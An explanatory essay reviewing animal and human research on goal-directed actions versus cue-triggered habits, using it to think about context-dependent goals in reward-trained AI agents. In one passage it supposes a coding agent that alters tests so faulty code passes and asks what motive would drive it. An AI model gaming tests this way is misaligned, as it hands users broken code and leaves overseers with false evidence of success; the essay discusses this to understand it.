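# What cue-triggered habits in animals suggest about context-dependent goals in trained AI

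## Goals, habits and cues: the question and the terms

People and other animals perform a goal-directed action because they expect a certain outcome and currently value it. A habit is an action triggered by a cue that was present when the action earned rewards, whatever the outcome is now worth. The two can look the same from the outside, so experimenters tell them apart by making the outcome worthless after training and watching whether the action stops. This procedure is called outcome devaluation. Much of the evidence comes from rats pressing levers for food. The distinction now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers train AI systems by reward and then have to work out what the training has produced.

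Wood, Mazar and Neal (2022) give an everyday example, taken from Kruglanski and Szumowska. A professor walks across campus towards the doorway he has used for years. He knows it is closed for renovation but heads for it anyway, then notices his mistake and turns towards another entrance. Before the door closed, an observer could not have told whether he took that route because it led to his office or because the familiar path triggered the turn, since both explanations predicted the same walk.

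The same doubt arises about an AI agent, a program that acts over many steps, with later steps depending on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests before it hands in its work. It may do so because its goal is working code and it predicts that the tests will expose errors. Or a folder named "tests" may trigger the command, because running it when such a folder was in view tended to be followed by a high score during training. A common way to judge an agent's goal is to compare its actions with the best possible actions for some candidate goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that failure on such a measure is ambiguous, since an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill. Success is ambiguous too, since the coding agent may run the tests either to find errors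 or in response to the folder.

In this field, an action is anything the subject does that can change what happens next, such as pressing a lever or sending a command. The outcome is what the action brings, such as a food pellet or a passed test. A cue is a particular signal that comes before or accompanies an action or a reward, such as a light, a smell or a line in a prompt. A context is the wider setting, such as a cage, a room or a type of task. Cues and contexts can overlap. Bouton (2021) notes in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that the box in which a rat learned to press can itself be the stimulus that controls the habit. Engineers use "context" more narrowly, to mean the text available to a language model when it replies. That text can contain a cue, such as a single odd phrase, and also establish a context in the psychologist's sense,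 such as a customer complaint or a programming job.

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, set two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. The action has to reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and the subject has to want that outcome at the moment of choice. An experimenter can test the first condition by breaking the link between action and outcome, for example by handing out food whether or not the animal presses a lever, and the second by making the food unappealing while leaving the link intact. The professor's closed door broke the link, since his office was worth as much to him as before but the path no longer led there. Leaving the door open and moving his department to another building would instead devalue the outcome.

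Many writers also describe habits as effortless, unintended or automatic. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* treats that description as too simple and instead classifies an action by what it varies with. If Tom drinks a beer after work in order to get drunk, another drink with the same effect should do just as well. If the drinking is a habit, it should vary more with the setting than with the effect. This distinction is useful for machines because it doesn't require deciding whether a machine has intentions or makes an effort.

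### Learning by reward

A hungry rat that gets a pellet for pressing a lever comes to press it more. One old explanation, Edward Thorndike's law of effect, is that each reward strengthens a bond between the situation and the response. On that account, the rat presses because of past rewards and need not have the pellet in mind. A goal-directed rat, by contrast, has learned that pressing produces pellets, and it presses if it wants one.

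Machine learning has a similar ambiguity. In reinforcement learning, a system uses a numerical reward to learn a policy, which is a rule that turns what it observes into actions. A language model's policy is encoded in its weights, the numbers that training sets. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In reward training, the model then produces answers or, as an agent, long sequences of actions. A grader (a program, another model or a person) scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, regard multi-step training with a reward based on the outcome of the whole episode as the machine setting closest to an animal experiment. In that setting, the agent's actions affect what happens to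 it.

Reward changes the model's weights, but training does not require the finished policy to predict reward or anything else. A policy can be as simple as a list of responses to situations, or it can involve an elaborate search through possible futures. If both kinds produce the same actions in training, they earn the same score, so the developer cannot tell from the score which one training has produced.

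### Stored values and planned values

Reinforcement learning gives the distinction a more exact form. Under model-free control, the subject chooses by values or tendencies learned from past reward. Under model-based control, it predicts the outcomes of its options and chooses by how much it values those outcomes now. The "model" in these names is an internal model of what leads to what in the world, so being a language model does not by itself make a system "model-based".

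Take a rat with one lever, and let a pellet be worth 1. A model-free learner keeps a single number, Q, for the value of pressing, and after each press it corrects the number by a fraction of the error:

Q ← Q + 0.2(r − Q)

Here r is the reward just received and 0.2 is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. This is a simplified form of Q-learning. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule, which also adds the estimated value of the best action at the next step, but a press that ends the episode has no next step. If Q starts at zero, the first rewarded press raises it to 0.2, the second to 0.36 and the third to about 0.49. Each rewarded press closes a fifth of the remaining gap between Q and 1, so Q equals 1 − 0.8ⁿ after n rewarded presses, or about 0.89 after ten.

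Now the experimenter makes the pellets worthless while the rat is away from the lever, for instance by letting it eat some and then making it ill. The stored value stays at 0.89 because the rule runs only when the rat presses and an outcome follows. If the rat goes back to the lever and each press brings a reward of 0, Q falls to 0.71, then to 0.57, and takes ten presses to drop below 0.1.

A model-based learner computes the value of pressing when it needs it:

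value of pressing = chance of a pellet × present worth of a pellet

If every press has produced a reward, the chance of reward is 1 and the value of pressing before the illness is 1 × 1 = 1. After the illness, the value is 1 × 0 = 0, even before the rat touches the lever again. The rat has combined two facts that it learned separately, without ever having experienced something bad after pressing.

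This is why experimenters run the decisive session as an extinction test, in which pressing earns nothing. If the lever still delivered the spoiled pellets, a model-free rat would soon learn from them and stop as well, and the two kinds of control would look alike again. Because no reward arrives, the stored value falls during the test even in a rat that still likes pellets. Experimenters therefore compare rats whose pellets were devalued with rats whose pellets were not. Model-free rats from the two groups would both start with a stored value of 0.89 and decline together, while planners from the two groups would differ from the first press.

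Planning copes much better with new information, but stored values are still useful because planning takes more computation. With two options at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 sequences to consider, and the number doubles with every further step. A stored value takes one look-up. Carvalho and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, since a stored answer is quick to use but covers only a question chosen in advance. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) observe that a practised driver changes gear without thought and so has attention to spare for pedestrians. The same practice becomes a liability in a country where people drive on the other side of the road.

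Researchers commonly equate habit with model-free control and goal-directed action with model-based control. The pairing is useful, but some psychologists dispute that habits are model-free. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that a model-free learner is driven entirely by reward, whereas a habit is supposed to be independent of its outcome. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* argues from computational modelling that habits grow through repetition alone. Replacing r in the rule with 1 for every press, rewarded or not, gives a simple version of this account. After ten rewarded presses, the tendency to press has a strength of 0.89 in both accounts. An unrewarded press then lowers the model-free value to 0.71 but raises the repetition-based strength to 0.91. Both accounts still predict that pressing continues at first after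 the reward is devalued, which is the most important prediction for telling a habit from a goal.

AI engineers call a training method model-free if it does not use an explicit model of the environment. The term describes only the method. The resulting policy may still do some planning, so we cannot tell from the algorithm's name whether a trained network plans.

### Four possibilities

So far the choice has been between a goal and a habit. Cues add two more possibilities. Besides triggering a fixed response, a cue can activate a goal that was inactive before, or strengthen an action that was going to happen anyway. In principle, two changes to the situation are enough to distinguish all four possibilities.

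| What lies behind the action | Training: cue present, outcome valuable | Without the cue, outcome still valuable | Cue present, outcome worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing goal | Acts | Acts | Stops |
| Habit | Acts | Does not act | Continues |
| Cue-triggered goal | Acts | Does not act | Stops |
| Cue-strengthened action | Acts, more than it would without the cue | Acts, but less | The extra part that the cue adds survives |

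The coding agent can illustrate the first three. Suppose the cue is a folder named "tests", and the user makes the outcome worthless by announcing that nobody will ever run the code. An agent with a standing goal of producing working code checks its work even when the folder is missing, perhaps by writing its own tests, and stops checking after the announcement. An agent with a habit of running the tests hands in unchecked code when the folder is missing, and keeps running the tests after the announcement when the folder is there. An agent with a cue-triggered goal also leaves its work unchecked when the folder is missing. When the folder is there, it pursues working code by whatever means are available, but it stops once working code has no value. A cue-triggered goal is one kind of context-dependent goal, which is any goal that guides behaviour in some situations and is inactive in others.

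The idea of a cue-strengthened action comes from separate research on Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, in which a cue that has been paired with a reward, but never with the action, increases reward-seeking. *General Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in humans* gives the example of a fast-food sign, which may draw a passer-by to that chain for a hamburger or to the nearest place that serves food. Suppose a rat presses a lever ten times a minute in silence and sixteen times a minute during a tone that used to accompany food pellets. After the pellets are devalued, the rates might be three and nine. Overall pressing has fallen, so part of it was goal-directed, but the tone still adds six presses a minute. *Alcohol devaluation has dissociable effects on distinct components of alcohol behaviour* reports this pattern in people choosing between alcohol and soft drinks. This pattern is predicted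 for specific transfer, in which a cue for one reward favours the action that earns that same reward. General transfer, in which a food cue increases food-seeking of any kind, tends to disappear when the animal is full.

The table simplifies real cases, because an action that continues after devaluation may not be a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions look like habits when the devaluation is too weak. Even when the devaluation is effective, Gillan and colleagues point out, the test cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control. *Model-based control can give rise to devaluation-insensitive choice* argues that a planner can also keep performing the action after devaluation. It might, for example, treat the devaluation as belonging to a different situation and keep using the outcome's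 old value. For reasons like these, Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, want positive evidence that the stimulus controls the response, as well as evidence that the outcome does not. Removing the cue supplies some of that positive evidence.

The effect of removing a cue is hard to interpret because, in the formula for planned value, a cue can change either the present worth of the outcome or the chance that the action will produce it. Someone who wants coffee walks past a closed kiosk because they know they can't get any there. Similarly, a rat whose lever delivers pellets only while a tone sounds has good reason to leave the lever alone in silence, even if it wants pellets all day. Its behaviour would match the row for a cue-triggered goal, even though the goal never went away. To show that a cue switches a goal on, an experimenter has to remove the cue while the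 subject still has reason to expect that the action will work.

All four possibilities produce the action in training, where the cue is present and the outcome is worth having, so neither more training of the same kind nor a test that closely resembles it will tell them apart. They lead to different behavior in new situations, which an AI system may not meet until after release. Suppose an agent sometimes alters the tests so that faulty code passes. If it does this because it has a standing goal of getting high scores, it will probably look for other ways to get them when there are no tests to alter. If it does this out of habit, it would make the same edit whenever the cue appears, even when no score depends on it. If the cue triggers the goal, evaluators whose tests lack the cue would see nothing wrong, but users who supplied it would get an agent that can find new ways to pursue the goal.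 This last case is of particular interest to AI safety because of a proposal that reward training produces motivations tied to the situations in which the reward was given.

The remedies also differ. Telling the agent that a high score no longer matters should stop the behavior if a goal drives it, but should do little if it is a habit. Keeping the cue out of the agent's input should work against both a habit and a cue-triggered goal, for as long as the cue can be kept out, but would not affect a standing goal.

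## Lever pressing for a reward made worthless

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported an experiment that became the model for later devaluation tests. The two Cambridge psychologists wanted to know whether a rat that presses a lever for food has the food in mind.

*A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes a procedure in which hungry rats first learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, while pellets of the other kind arrived free, whatever the rat was doing. The experimenters then removed the lever, let each rat eat one of the two kinds, and made it ill afterwards, until it refused to eat that kind. For some rats this was the pellet they had earned, and for others it was the free one. When the lever came back, pressing it no longer produced anything.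 The rats that now refused their earned pellet pressed less than the rats that refused the free one.

The rats could not reach the lever during the pairings, so no press ever led to illness, and a purely model-free rat had no reason to press less. A hungry rat that merely likes a pellet less still has a reason to press for it, so the experimenters continued the pairings until the rats refused the food. This refusal confirmed that the pellets had lost their value before the test began. The experimenters ran the test in extinction so that new experience with the pellets could not affect the result.

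The free pellets provided the control. Besides putting a rat off one food, illness may leave it weak, wary of eating in general, or uneasy in a box that reminds it of the food. Comparing sick rats with healthy ones would not separate these effects. In this experiment, every rat ate both foods in the same box, fell ill, and turned against one of the foods. The groups differed only in whether the lever had produced the food they now refused. If illness had just made the rats sluggish or nervous, both groups would have slowed their lever pressing equally.

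Thorndike's law of effect cannot easily explain the result, because both groups had earned rewards by pressing and so should have had equally strong bonds between lever and press. The difference makes sense if the rats knew which food the lever produced. Other researchers have since found the same effect in people and monkeys.

### Reward schedules and the amount of training

Three reports before Adams and Dickinson's, by Morrison and Collyer in 1974, Holman in 1975 and Adams in 1980, described rats that kept pressing for a food they no longer wanted. Perez and Dickinson point to a difference in how the lever delivered food. The earlier experimenters had used an interval schedule, on which a pellet becomes available after a certain average time and the next press collects it, so extra presses bring little extra food. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, on which every press has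 the same chance of producing a pellet.

Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules in 1983. Rats press faster on a ratio schedule, so without matching, the two groups would also have differed in how often a press produced a pellet and how much food they received. The experimenters therefore matched the groups on the chance of a pellet per press in one comparison and on pellets per minute in another. In both, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio rats but not in the interval rats.

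The schedules still differed in how much a rat gained by pressing more. If B is the number of presses per minute and Y the number of pellets per minute, then:

ratio schedule: Y = nB

interval schedule: Y = B / (tB + a)

Here n is the chance of a pellet per press, t is the average interval in minutes, and a is a constant that depends on the set-up. Suppose a rat raises its rate from 10 presses a minute to 20 and then to 40. On a ratio schedule with n = 0.1, it earns 1 pellet a minute, then 2, then 4. On an interval schedule with t = 0.5 and a = 1, it earns only about 1.7 pellets a minute, then 1.8, then 1.9.

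Perez and Dickinson build a theory on this difference. In their simulations, the more closely a rat's presses and pellets rise and fall together over the last 400 seconds, the stronger its goal-directed pressing. A separate habit system learns from how often a reward closely follows a press, and the strengths of the two systems add together to drive pressing. According to the theory, a rat that presses at a steady rate after long training rarely experiences what happens when it presses much more or much less, so it gets little new evidence that the food depends on its pressing.

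Two further findings fit the idea. Reed found in 2001 that people playing an investment game judged a key press to be more effective when it paid out on a ratio schedule, even when the chance of a payout per press was matched. Urcelay and Jonkman reported in 2019 that delaying a rat's food by 20 seconds abolished the effect of devaluation.

Rats trained with two levers can keep goal-directed control of their pressing. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) trained rats with one lever for grain pellets and another for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. When they devalued one food, the rats pressed less on the lever that had produced it, even when it was the only lever in the test. Other rats had the same kind of training with a single lever and received the second food without having to press. These rats pressed just as much whichever food had been devalued. Training on an interval schedule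 therefore doesn't always produce a habit.

Adams showed in 1982 that the amount of training also matters. According to Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014) in *Habits as action sequences*, rats that had made around 250 rewarded presses pressed less once illness had put them off the food, but rats that had made around 500 kept pressing even though they no longer wanted it.

A recent mouse experiment isolates the effect of training more cleanly. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) held each mouse's head still with a ring attached to its skull, a set-up that will let microscopes follow the same brain cells for days. The mice, whose water was restricted, pressed a lever for drops of a chocolate or vanilla drink. After learning to press and spending a day on a shorter interval, they all moved to an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds.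 One group stayed on it for two days and the other for seven.

The experimenters devalued the drink by letting the mice fill up on it. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes of unlimited access to the flavour it had worked for, and before another, the same access to the other flavour. Comparing the two tests separates a loss of interest in one flavour from general fullness. Among the 27 mice, those trained for two days pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned, while those trained for seven days pressed about as much in both tests.

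Manusky and colleagues then reversed the effect of pressing. A drink now arrived every 20 seconds without a press, but each press restarted the wait, so the mice could get the most drinks by leaving the lever alone. The seven-day mice pressed more than the two-day mice and received fewer drinks. They had become insensitive to both the drink's value and the lever's effect, and Dolan and Dayan require a goal-directed action to reflect both. The two-day mice passed both tests, although they had also trained on an interval schedule. Such schedules seem to speed up the change to habit, but they don't cause it immediately.

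Damage to different parts of the brain can remove either kind of control and leave the other working. *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, by Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, reviews the evidence from rodents, much of which concerns the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Animals without a working dorsomedial striatum, the part nearer the midline, press out of habit. If the dorsolateral striatum, further out, stops working, animals with a habit become sensitive to devaluation again. Neighbouring regions of the prefrontal cortex and of the amygdala also divide along these lines. According to Goodman's *Place vs. Response Learning* (2021), the dorsolateral striatum supports learning to make a particular turn in a maze, while the hippocampus supports learning where the food is. Manusky and colleagues silenced the dorsolateral striatum with a drug that acted only on cells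 carrying an added receptor, and gave it only after training, before the tests. Overtrained mice with the receptor adjusted to devaluation again, whereas those given the drug without the receptor did not. Because the test was unrewarded, the mice could not have learned during it which flavour the lever produced. They must have known this even while it had no effect on their pressing.

### Three accounts of how habits form

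Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that model-free and model-based control operate side by side, and that whichever has the more certain estimate controls the action. Early in training, model-based planning has the advantage because the animal needs only a few experiences to learn that the lever produces food, while a stored model-free value needs many rewards to become accurate. The stored value becomes more reliable with practice, but planning keeps some error because the animal has to work through the steps afresh each time and can do so only approximately.

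Some invented numbers show how control of lever pressing could shift from a plan to a stored value. Suppose that after n rewards the uncertainty of the stored value is 1/n and that of the plan is 0.02 + 0.2/n. After 10 rewards these are 0.10 and 0.04, so the plan controls pressing because it is less uncertain. The two are equal at 40 rewards, and after 100 they are 0.010 and 0.022, so the stored value is in control. Devaluing the food would therefore reduce pressing after 10 rewards but not after 100.

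This account predicts that an action one step away from the food will remain goal-directed for longer than an action several steps away, because a short plan accumulates less error. It also predicts that an unexpected change in the environment will return control to planning by making the stored values less certain. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* presents a later model in the same family, in which planning is worthwhile only when the better answer justifies the time it takes.

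Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argue that habits grow through repetition alone, so practice should build a habit equally well with or without a reward. They classify both model-free and model-based learning as goal-directed.

However, repetition alone can't explain the schedule effect, because rats on ratio schedules press faster and so repeat the action more, yet they are the ones that stay sensitive to devaluation. The account therefore also needs an arbitrator, a mechanism that gives goal-directed control more influence when outcomes clearly depend on actions. Watson and colleagues observe that the arbitrator lets the theory accommodate findings that seem to contradict it, and that direct experimental support is still missing.

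Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine suggest that habits form when practiced actions merge into sequences that an animal chooses and runs as single units. A rat in a box with one lever presses it, checks the food tray and presses again. One such unit is checking the tray and then pressing. The pellet arrives in the middle of this unit, so changing the pellet's worth doesn't change the value of the whole unit. Watson and colleagues give the everyday parallel of someone who sets out for work meaning to stop at the dry cleaner's but follows the familiar route straight to the office.

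On this view, an animal should carry on if the worthless food comes inside a sequence of actions, but stop if it comes at the end. A purely model-free habit should persist in both cases. The account also explains why training with two levers keeps rats sensitive to devaluation. After checking the tray, the rat may go to either lever, so the order varies and no fixed sequence can form. Supporters of model-free habits need a different explanation, for instance that the values of the two levers keep changing, so the stored estimates never become certain enough to control behavior.

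Dezfouli and colleagues looked for action sequences in a two-step choice task. Fifteen people each completed 270 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two options, each of which usually led to one slot machine but sometimes to the other. They then chose one of that machine's two arms. After a rewarded trial, people who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their second, even when they had reached the other machine, where the previous reward did not indicate which arm was better. They seem to have selected both choices as a unit, which a step-by-step model-free learner would not do.

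The sequence account also led them to the unusual prediction that overtrained rats would become goal-directed again during a long extinction test. A fixed sequence is fast, which is valuable while food keeps arriving. When the food stops, the rat gains less from speed, so the sequence should break up. The experimenters gave 20 rats about 450 rewards of sugar solution, then paired the solution with illness for half of them. The two groups pressed at similar rates in the first five minutes of the test, but by the last five minutes the rats that had been ill pressed significantly less.

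That result challenges the idea that habits are permanent, but it doesn't settle which theory is right. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of food also changes the context and makes the environment less predictable. In Daw and colleagues' account, greater unpredictability could also bring planning back. The control rats were injected with salt water and never fell ill, so the comparison is also less strict than Adams and Dickinson's, in which every rat fell ill.

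### Attempts to train habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues repeated the overtraining experiment with people in 2009. Thirty-one volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn two snacks, M&M's and Fritos. An abstract picture showed which snack was available, and the snacks came on an interval schedule averaging ten seconds. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and pressed the keys again in a test that delivered no snacks. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, but the three-day group kept pressing for it, as overtrained rats do.

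For nearly a decade this was the only experiment to show that longer training made people's actions less sensitive to devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five more attempts, with 304 participants in total, and none found that more training made behaviour more habitual.

| Task | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
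|---|---|---|---|
| Press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 trials, or 96 over two days |
| Press a key to win pictured coins | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture, same people |
| Tricomi's snack task, New York | 64 | One day, 1,897 presses on average | Three days, 8,642 presses on average |
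| Tricomi's snack task, Amsterdam | 51 | One day, 2,105 presses on average | Three days, 11,407 presses on average |

In the shock task, a signal on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which participants could prevent by pressing the left pedal, and the right side worked the same way. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the stimulator and told the participants so. Most people stopped pressing the pedal on that side, whereas someone with a habit should have continued. Responses to the harmless signal fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the signal that still meant a shock. The longer training made no significant difference.

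Participants in that task could ignore one side of the screen, so for the noise task de Wit and colleagues moved the signals to the centre and used abstract pictures instead. They devalued one response by removing an earpiece. This experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but the differences did not follow the expected order. People given 96 trials per signal were no less sensitive to devaluation than people given only four.

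The coin task put people under time pressure. Participants practised with one pair of pictures for three days and another pair for one day, and were then told of a "stock market crash" that made some coins costly to collect. Each picture then appeared for one second, and participants had to respond for the coins that were still good and hold back for the costly ones. They made about as many mistakes with the pictures they had practised for one day as with those they had practised for three.

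The two snack experiments followed Tricomi's procedure closely, though the Amsterdam one used popcorn instead of Fritos. Participants wanted the snack less after eating their fill, and they pressed less for it, to a similar extent after one day of training and after three. For the coin task and both snack experiments, the data favoured a model without an effect of training on devaluation by a factor of about four, which is moderate evidence that the effect was absent rather than just hard to detect. Amsterdam participants with three days of practice agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to remember to, which suggests that pressing felt more automatic even though it still depended on whether they wanted the snack.

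De Wit and colleagues used larger samples than Tricomi's, with at least 24 people per group wherever they compared groups. Eight per group would have given a good chance of finding the original effect if it was as large as it appeared. But the researchers did identify two differences from the original study: their participants were not in a noisy and possibly stressful scanner, and participants were told every day, not just on the first, that they didn't have to press for food they didn't want.

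Later work makes the scanner an unlikely explanation. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe two further attempts at the snack experiment, one by Pool and colleagues at several sites and one by Gera and colleagues that again scanned participants. Neither found that longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation.

Pool and colleagues nevertheless suspected that habits were present. When they sorted participants by how much each had adjusted to devaluation, about two thirds fell into a group that had hardly adjusted. They suggested that the task may create habits within a single day, so that two more days have no further effect.

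Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in July 2026. They suspected that many of the apparently habitual participants still wanted the snack, so they replaced food with money. Pictures of gold bars and diamonds stood for earnings, and after training, participants were told that one of them would now reduce their pay. Of 107 participants, 71 fell into the group that adjusted strongly, and the other 36 mostly adjusted somewhat. If one day of practice were enough to create a habit, most people should have kept pressing for the picture that now lost them money. Longer training did not make people more habitual either. Forty of the 52 people with three days of training were in the strongly adjusting group, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day.

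Tests that change what the action does, instead of what the outcome is worth, have not revealed habits in people either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, from 2025, reports three preregistered experiments in which a key press at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People with three days of practice reduced their pressing as much as people with less practice. Overtrained mice in a comparable test had kept pressing even though it lost them rewards.

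Habits do show up when people have too little time to think. Hardwick and colleagues made participants respond at set moments after a signal. When rushed, participants made the response they had practised, even though it was now wrong. With a little more time, they responded correctly. This suggests that practice had built a habit they could usually suppress, but time pressure may not reveal insensitivity to devaluation. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared a devaluation test with a remapping test, in which people must unlearn which response goes with which signal, and found that time pressure gave different results in the two.

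### How far "more training makes habits" holds

The rule that long training makes lever pressing habitual holds reasonably well for rodents with one lever and one food to earn. The 2026 mouse experiment is good evidence for it because the two groups differed in length of training but not in schedule, and because silencing one brain region restored goal-directed control. But even in rodents, the number of rewards is only part of the explanation. A second lever can keep an animal goal-directed through long training, and a delay before the food can make an animal insensitive to the food's value without any extra training.

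The rule has little support so far in laboratory studies of people. One experiment with 31 participants found the effect, but several larger ones did not. Repetition may still change people's behaviour, because three days of key pressing may be too few to form a habit. de Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range from 18 to 254. The human tasks also did not closely reproduce the conditions under which rats form habits. Participants usually switched between two responses for two different outcomes, and rats with two levers also tend to stay goal-directed.

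AI developers therefore can't use this work to predict how many training steps it takes for habits to form. The animal results suggest it is more useful to ask whether different actions led to different outcomes during training, and whether the steps always came in the same order. Finding out whether these conditions have the same effect on neural networks would require tests on networks.

A devaluation test can show that an animal is pursuing a goal without showing whether a cue triggered that goal. Adams and Dickinson's rats had learned which food the lever produced, and they pressed less when they no longer wanted it, so their pressing was not purely a habit. But the same lever was in view during both training and testing, so the result fits a standing goal and a cue-triggered goal equally well.

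## Contexts and cues that change what animals and people work for

A devaluation test usually uses the same box and lever the animal was trained with, so the surroundings may affect the result without anyone noticing. Several laboratories have therefore run the test in another place, or added a sound or a picture. In some of these experiments, rats pressed less for an unwanted food in one place but as much as ever in another.

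### Junk food and the place where rats ate it

In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, Kendig, Cheung and colleagues (2016) first let 28 rats get to know two places. One smelled of vanilla and had striped walls and a smooth floor, and the other smelled of peppermint and had spotted walls and a sandpaper floor. The rats spent an hour a day in these places, alternating between the two for two weeks. They always found Oreos, Pringles and jelly snakes in one and ordinary laboratory chow in the other. They had plenty of chow at home, so they weren't hungry, but by the end they consumed about eight times as many calories in the junk-food place as in the chow place.

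The experimenters then rationed the rats' food and taught them to press two levers in a third place, the same kind of box without the smells or decorations. One lever produced grain pellets and the other a sugar solution, and by the end of training about one press in ten produced food. Training with two levers and using a ratio schedule both tend to keep pressing goal-directed, so these rats should have been sensitive to devaluation. Before each test, a rat had an hour of free access to one of the two foods. It then spent ten minutes in one of the three places with no levers available, and five more minutes there with both levers available but producing no food. Every rat took the test in all three places.

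In the training place and the chow place, the rats pressed less on the lever for the food they had just filled up on. In the junk-food place, they pressed both levers about equally. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if devaluation had no effect, was 0.01 in the training place, 0.019 in the chow place and 0.58 in the junk-food place. Kendig and colleagues also found that the difference between the places was significant (p = 0.033), which the separate results could not show. Total pressing was about the same in all three places, so the junk-food place changed how the rats divided their presses between the levers, rather than just making them more or less active.

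A second experiment tested whether a reminder of chow could undo the effect. Twenty new rats heard one sound during their junk-food sessions and another during their chow sessions, and later took the devaluation test in the junk-food place with one of the two sounds playing. When the chow sound played, they clearly favoured the lever for the food they still wanted (p = 0.001), and did so for almost all of the five-minute test. When the junk-food sound played, the preference was not quite significant (p = 0.063) and was reliable only in the first minute. The effects of the two sounds differed significantly (p = 0.038).

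So the chow sound helped, but the loss of sensitivity in the junk-food place was less complete than in the first experiment. The junk-food sound also did no harm when the experimenters played it in the chow place. It isn't clear what the chow sound meant to the rats, because they had eaten little chow while hearing it. Kendig and colleagues suggest that it may have reminded the rats of a duller food, or of the chow place in general. They rule out mere distraction because the sound didn't change the total amount of pressing.

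To check whether the rats had failed to feel full in the junk-food place, the experimenters let some rats fill up on pellets and others on sugar solution, then offered all of them pellets there. The rats that had already had pellets ate far fewer. They evidently had less appetite for pellets, yet a similar loss of appetite had not guided their choice in the lever tests. A rat that is eating can taste the food, whereas a rat at the lever has to remember that it no longer wants it.

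Kendig and colleagues call the pressing in the junk-food place habitual. It was insensitive to devaluation, but no rat had ever earned anything by pressing a lever there, so the place can't have been the cue for an old habit. The levers may have been the cue, since they were present throughout training. In that case, the junk-food place weakened goal-directed control, which allowed the levers to trigger the habit. The rats could also have been planning, if the place led them to expect that any food there would be worth having.

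The design came from two earlier experiments with drugs. Ostlund and colleagues gave rats alcohol before putting them in one place and salt water before putting them in another, then trained them to press for food in a third. Devaluing the food later reduced their pressing in the salt-water place but not in the alcohol place. Furlong and colleagues found the same with methamphetamine. The rats were sober during the tests and were working for food, so neither intoxication nor a search for the drug explains the result. Ostlund's rats became sensitive to devaluation again once their presses delivered the food, which fits the idea that they could still use the food's value when reminded of it.

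### Habits that stay behind when the animal moves

In those experiments, moving a rat to a new place took away goal-directed control. Mark Bouton's laboratory has found that a move can also restore it, if long practice has turned the rat's pressing into a habit.

*Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference* (Steinfeld, 2019) describes an experiment that Thrailkill and Bouton published in 2015. They trained rats for a short or a long time to press a lever for food pellets, then made half of them averse to the pellets. They tested all the rats in the training box and in a second box that the rats knew but had never pressed in. All the rats pressed less in the second box, but among those with short training, the difference between averse rats and the others was the same in both boxes. As an invented example, suppose ordinary rats press 20 times a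 minute in the training box and 14 in the second, while averse rats press 12 times and 6. The gap of eight presses, which depends on the pellet's value, is the same in both boxes, while the pressing that continues despite the aversion falls by half.

Steinfeld then asked whether forming a habit destroys the goal-directed control that came before it. Sixteen rats pressed a lever for three sessions in box A, too few to form a habit, and then for twelve sessions in box B. The experimenters made half the rats averse to the pellets, using both boxes so that the aversion would not be tied to one. Back in box A, the averse rats pressed less than the others. In box B, the difference was smaller and not significant. A larger experiment with 48 rats added a box C, where the rats had spent time but never pressed, and averse rats pressed less there too. Goal-directed control seems to return when a rat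 leaves the place where it formed the habit, even if it doesn't go back to where it first learned to press.

These results are weaker than they first appear. The test of whether the effect of devaluation differs between places gave Kendig and colleagues their best evidence, but it was not significant in either of Steinfeld's experiments. In the larger one, the averse rats also tended to press less in the habit box (p = 0.094). The data fit a habit confined to box B, but they also fit a modest effect of devaluation everywhere that happened to reach significance in only some boxes. In another of Steinfeld's experiments, well-practised rats were moved to a new box. They adjusted to devaluation in their first session there but not in the next three, which Steinfeld found difficult to explain.

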